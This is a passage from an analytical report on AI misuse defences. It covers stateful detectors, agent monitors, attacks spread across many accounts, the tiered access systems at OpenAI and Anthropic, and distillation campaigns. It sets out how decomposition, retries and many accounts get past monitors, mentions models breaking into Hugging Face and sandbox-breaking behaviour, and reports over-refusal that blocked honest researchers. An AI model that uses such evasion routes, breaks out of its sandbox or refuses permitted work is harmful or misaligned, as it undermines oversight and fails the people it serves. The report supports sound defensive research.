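Finally, nobody can compute L for a real model, because that would require checking every possible question against everything a user might already know. Tests find only the worst case among those tried. If L were 2 but the provider had estimated it at 0.5, the example's defence would allow a total leakage of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

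A provider could replace L with a theoretical maximum. For a single forbidden answer, leakage can't exceed ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the probability the user initially gives that answer. Leakage reaches this maximum when the user becomes certain of the answer. With four equally likely options, the maximum is 1.39, and only 0.36% of answers would get through. If p₀ is one in a million, the maximum is 13.8 and the share falls to 0.036%. The provider has to assume some minimum p₀ above zero, because otherwise leakage has no maximum.

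### Detectors that read a user's history

The randomised defence treats every user alike, but a provider that keeps records can look for users whose questions add up to something forbidden and leave everyone else alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of test data for such detectors. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests.

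They needed new data because models readily answered the old questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than one in a thousand questions in WMDP, the collection that Glukhov and colleagues had used. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from this collection to make them more harmful, and kept a new question only if it passed three filters:

- Three capable models that were willing to answer it all chose the same option.
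- A model with stricter safety training refused it.
- Weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The first filter left 4,042 candidates and the second left 1,227. After applying the third and removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 50 biology questions, about 1% of those generated. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions. The filters ensure that a weak model's improvement comes from the stronger model's help. But agreement among three models does not prove that an answer is right, since models often make the same mistakes.

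A weak model with access to GPT-5 could answer 51% of the biology questions by splitting them into permitted ones, while GPT-5 answered only 1% correctly when asked directly.

To test detectors, Brown and colleagues mixed fragments of these questions with fragments of the original WMDP questions, which they counted as harmless. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored only 0.60 on single fragments. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76.

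Brown and colleagues then let detectors judge users by their past queries. A detector that checks only the latest queries fails if the user asks enough harmless questions between the suspicious ones to push those out of view. Brown and colleagues' detector instead rates every query and keeps the most suspicious ones, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400. A model then uses these queries together to classify the user as harmful or not.

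| Model making the decision | Score from one query | Score from the user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters, trained for the task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The query history helped the larger model much more, which suggests that it is useful mainly when the model can infer how the queries fit together.

Even with the history, between 81% and 87% of the detector's flags were wrong when it was set to catch 90% of harmful users. This share stayed roughly the same whether one in ten of a harmful user's queries was harmful or only one in 4,000. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector works well even when harmful queries are mixed with many harmless ones. But at a rate of one in 4,000, a user with 400 queries would usually have asked nothing harmful, so no detector could recognise them. If these figures come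 from histories of about 400 queries, the steady error rate may mainly reflect the proportion of harmful users in the sample.

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors on newer models, using 1,165 artificial conversations with AI agents that can send emails and use other tools. About half of the conversations split a harmful task into steps. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one given the whole conversation caught 96%.

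A false alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the better monitor would catch about 96 of them but could also flag up to 100,000 harmless ones.

The monitors also often flagged conversations at the wrong time. Ideally, the first flag comes after the agent has begun something harmful and before it completes the task. The monitor that read whole conversations did this in only 17% of harmful cases, and the best monitor did it in about 50%. Most badly timed flags came too early. An early flag can still prevent harm, but it is often based on preparatory steps that an honest user might also take.

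Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. With most of the models they tried, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, although no harm would have followed. A single language model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools. Each test covered only one conversation, so the results don't show how well a monitor would track one person's requests over several months.

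### Requests spread over accounts

Brown and colleagues' detector works only if the provider can link all of a user's queries to that user. They acknowledge that a user could switch accounts, but note that switching takes effort and may look suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a later paper with the same first author, drops this assumption. Its monitor groups similar requests from all accounts and evaluates each group as a whole. The paper reports that this monitor catches more misuse than standard ones, which do poorly when the evidence is spread over many accounts, and adds little delay for most users.

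Similar requests can also come from unrelated people. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that this limits what any monitor can achieve. Suppose a harmful task requires a piece of information that ten honest users request for every person who will misuse it, and nothing about their accounts distinguishes them. The provider has to refuse all eleven to be certain of stopping the misuse, and even stopping it half the time means refusing five honest users on average.

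In general, suppose stopping every harmful task would mean blocking N honest requests, and the provider is willing to block only B. If each user tries once, some harmful task succeeds with probability at least

1 − B / N.

Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because honest and harmful users ask for the same thing. They differ only in what they do with the answers, which the provider can't see.

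Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They gave one monitor perfect information about what each request provided. With a single record for all accounts, the monitor stopped every task in the main test but blocked 22% of the harmless requests. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no tasks if every request came from a new account.

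Realistic monitors did worse. Of those that blocked at most 1% of the harmless requests in the main test, the best stopped about 2% of the tasks. An adaptation of the method that groups requests across accounts stopped none. Grouping works better when few honest users want the same code, and Sun and colleagues deliberately included many who did, so this result is consistent with the earlier one.

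The provider is also better off if honest users keep the same accounts and misuse comes from new ones. Sun and colleagues calculate that the provider could then stop every first attempt at misuse while blocking 0.8% of harmless requests. Retries remove most of this advantage. If the provider limits itself to blocking 1% of harmless requests, a harmful task succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% of the time with sixteen. Users learn from each decision which requests get through, but the provider can't tell from it whether it blocked the right person.

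These figures come from constructed traffic. Public data do not show how often people combine answers from several accounts, or how many honest users ask for the same pieces, so the results cannot show how well a monitor would work on a real service.

To do better, the provider needs information or controls beyond the requests themselves. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable evidence of which accounts belong together, a cost for opening new ones, or permission to use the system only for specified purposes. These measures make access harder for honest users or require them to give up some privacy. A monitor can also link too many requests. If a company's employees share one account and the monitor treats them as one person, it may combine their innocent questions into something that looks harmful.

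Even if a provider linked all of a user's accounts perfectly, it would not count the user's requests to other providers. If five companies each limit a user to a total leakage of 0.1 and the answers are independent, someone who uses all five can reach a total leakage of up to 0.5.

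## Access tiers run by AI companies

A provider that can't separate honest requests from harmful ones by their wording can ask who is making them and why. For their strongest models, OpenAI now vets users who want help with advanced cybersecurity work, and Anthropic vets those who want help with cybersecurity or biology. Other users get full-quality answers on most subjects, but on restricted ones they get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

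### From rerouting to Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a fallback model with weaker cyber skills. The checks applied to whole accounts. An affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which required proof of identity. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect very little traffic and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

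Once a provider has moved an account to a weaker model, rewording the request doesn't bring the stronger one back. If the provider instead checks each request separately, an honest user can carry on after a false alarm, but someone trying to get around the restriction also gets another chance with each attempt.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know who its users were because a request to find vulnerabilities in code can look identical whether it comes from a programmer who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break in. By May 2026, the programme had three levels of access, which OpenAI described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber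 for tasks such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above the standard one. In November 2026, OpenAI described them on its help page as follows.

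| Level | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra, and access to the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber |

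The newest specialised model, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires further approval even within Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue users have also had to wait for the strongest general models. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it said a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by Blue users. In November, Blue users still had Astra only with standard safeguards, though OpenAI said it was working to change that.

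After a customer is approved, administrators must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and the customer may use it only on systems it owns or has permission to test. The customer may not resell its access or build it into a service for others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that partners such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike have a separate route that lets them put the models into their own security products. OpenAI then depends partly on these companies to know who is using the models and for what.

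### How often each tier answers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models respond to requests for advanced cybersecurity work, including bypassing logins and combining several weaknesses into one attack.

| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
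| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows use the same model. Daybreak Blue removes the separate system that screens requests but keeps the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. On these requests, the model's own refusals account for nearly all of the blocking. Blue may make a much larger difference to everyday defensive tasks, such as reviewing code, which this test does not cover.

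The test measures willingness rather than skill, and a more willing model is not always more skilled. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known weaknesses into working attacks, but in another it was worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The standard tier therefore has much of the Red tier's ability, but its model refuses restricted requests. If one gets through by mistake, the user receives the full-strength model's answer. Glukhov and colleagues' defence has the same weakness.

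The gap in skill appears to be growing with newer models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a CyberScoop report, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If that is right, a user who got past Astra's refusals would still lack some of the top tier's capabilities.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

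Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the pair in June. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain subjects. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The September versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), kept this arrangement, and so did the November versions.

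Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer can't save money by reconstructing Mythos from Fable. OpenAI also separates payment from permission, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

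Anthropic makes one exception based on the product rather than the customer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the cyber programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether customers fix them. The service gives them the stronger model's help with that task but doesn't let them send it arbitrary requests.

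Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happened to restricted requests under Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers check each request together with everything else the model reads, including files and search results. They look for four kinds of work:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware
- much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons
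- attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models.

When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Programmers who connect to Claude directly get no fallback answer unless they set up a fallback. The weaker models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. Help Net Security reports the same two fallback models for Fable 5.2.

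### What repetition can still gain

Neither company adds random noise to its answers. Refusals contain nothing to average, and combining replies from Opus 4.8 produces only its typical answer.

A user who can check whether an answer works can do better by asking the fallback model repeatedly until one does. Many cybersecurity tasks can be checked this way, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails. The protection then depends on how much less skilled the fallback model is and how firmly it refuses. The difference in skill may be modest. In a test described by Help Net Security, Anthropic asked models to rediscover 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that answer blocked requests, so the gap between Mythos and the actual fallback may be wider. Even so, refusals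 appear to contribute more to the restriction than the weaker model's lack of skill.

Users may also be able to exploit classifier mistakes by retrying. Their chance of success depends on how OpenAI's 1.5% completion rate is spread across requests. If every attempt at every request had an independent 1.5% chance of getting an answer, 46 attempts would give an even chance of at least one answer, and 153 would give a 90% chance. Retrying would achieve nothing if the model always answered the same 1.5% of requests and refused the rest. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the published average doesn't show where.

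OpenAI limits retries by watching for patterns. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, it can temporarily cut off a user whose activity exceeds certain thresholds. If it did so after ten blocked requests, and each request had an independent 1.5% chance of being answered, a user would have a 14% chance of getting at least one answer before losing access. Someone with ten such accounts would have a 78% chance.

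Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, copying and frontier model development, where false alarms are rarest. Requests in other categories, including cybersecurity, are free if they are blocked before the model starts to answer. If charged at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent. That won't deter someone who wants a single dangerous answer, but a million such requests would cost $10,000.

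Both companies tell users when a weaker model has answered. Otherwise, an honest user might unknowingly rely on an inferior answer. However, anyone probing the safeguards can also use the notice to learn which attempts failed. Anthropic lets users edit a blocked message and retry, which many people need because the classifiers make mistakes. A strict limit on retries would affect these people too.

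### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The best public evidence of people using many accounts comes from a case about copying a whole model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

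| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, technical details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. These are Anthropic's own conclusions about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

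On these figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped an average account, though some probably sent far more than others. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Monitoring each account separately would therefore have shown only a small part of the campaign, mixed with unrelated requests. The repetition of similar requests across accounts revealed the campaigns.

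The campaigns also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Most of this copying used Claude's normal, full-quality answers rather than degraded ones. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts got around a restriction on who could use the model. Moonshot's later activity comes closer to recovering something Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, the working behind its final answers. Anthropic does not report how much Moonshot recovered, or how good any of the resulting models were.

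In response, Anthropic built tools to find coordinated accounts and began sharing technical signs of copying with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help them recognise copying spread over several providers. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters used these routes most often. A programme that trusts security researchers can thus attract people who pretend to be researchers. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that, by November, Anthropic said its newest models had its strongest protections yet against copying.

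Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Cisco's security researchers found that cybercriminals outside the AI industry also divide their work across sessions on several companies' tools.

### What the tiers cost honest users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users, since most people never ask about viruses or malware. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development because the safeguards blocked so much of that work. A file or web page that the user hadn't written could also trigger a block.

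Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, and users asked both models for similar things, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary.

Security professionals have complained most about such blocks. OpenAI says that researchers encountered persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had built for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to the attack. He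 thought Daybreak Blue would solve this problem. But The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open models and remove their safeguards.

Verification takes time and excludes some people. An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Users can no longer sign in with a password or recover the account by email, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may be locked out permanently. Applicants who meet all these requirements may still be rejected. An independent researcher who needs Daybreak Red can't apply for it alone, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

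If an organisation doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, suspicious activity by one user can make everyone there lose access to the restricted models, including honest users. OpenAI allows appeals, and its page refers to a seven-day period for the restriction. Separate identifiers limit the loss of access to one person, but they require the organisation to let OpenAI tell its users apart.

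Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces privacy. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 30 days when it launched the models. Anthropic said it would use the data to deal with malicious activity and not for training. A shorter period would better protect customers' secrets but make it harder to connect requests made weeks apart.

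### Testing for reconstruction

OpenAI's completion rates measure how often a tier responds to a single restricted request, not how much a patient user could assemble from the answers. Anthropic's counts of blocked requests have the same limitation. A fall in blocks is good for honest users, but it doesn't show whether the permitted answers now reveal more when combined.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' test of a weak model with access to GPT-5 comes closer to measuring this. But GPT-5 is older than the models behind the current tiers, and the test involved no identity checks, bans or fallback models. To run a similar test on Fable or the standard tier of GPT-6, testers would need a set of restricted tasks and as many retries and accounts as a determined user could realistically get. They would then compare which tasks they could complete using the lower tier, using only the best freely available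 model, and using Mythos or Daybreak Red. The free model is needed for comparison because completing a task it can already do is not evidence of leakage from the tier.
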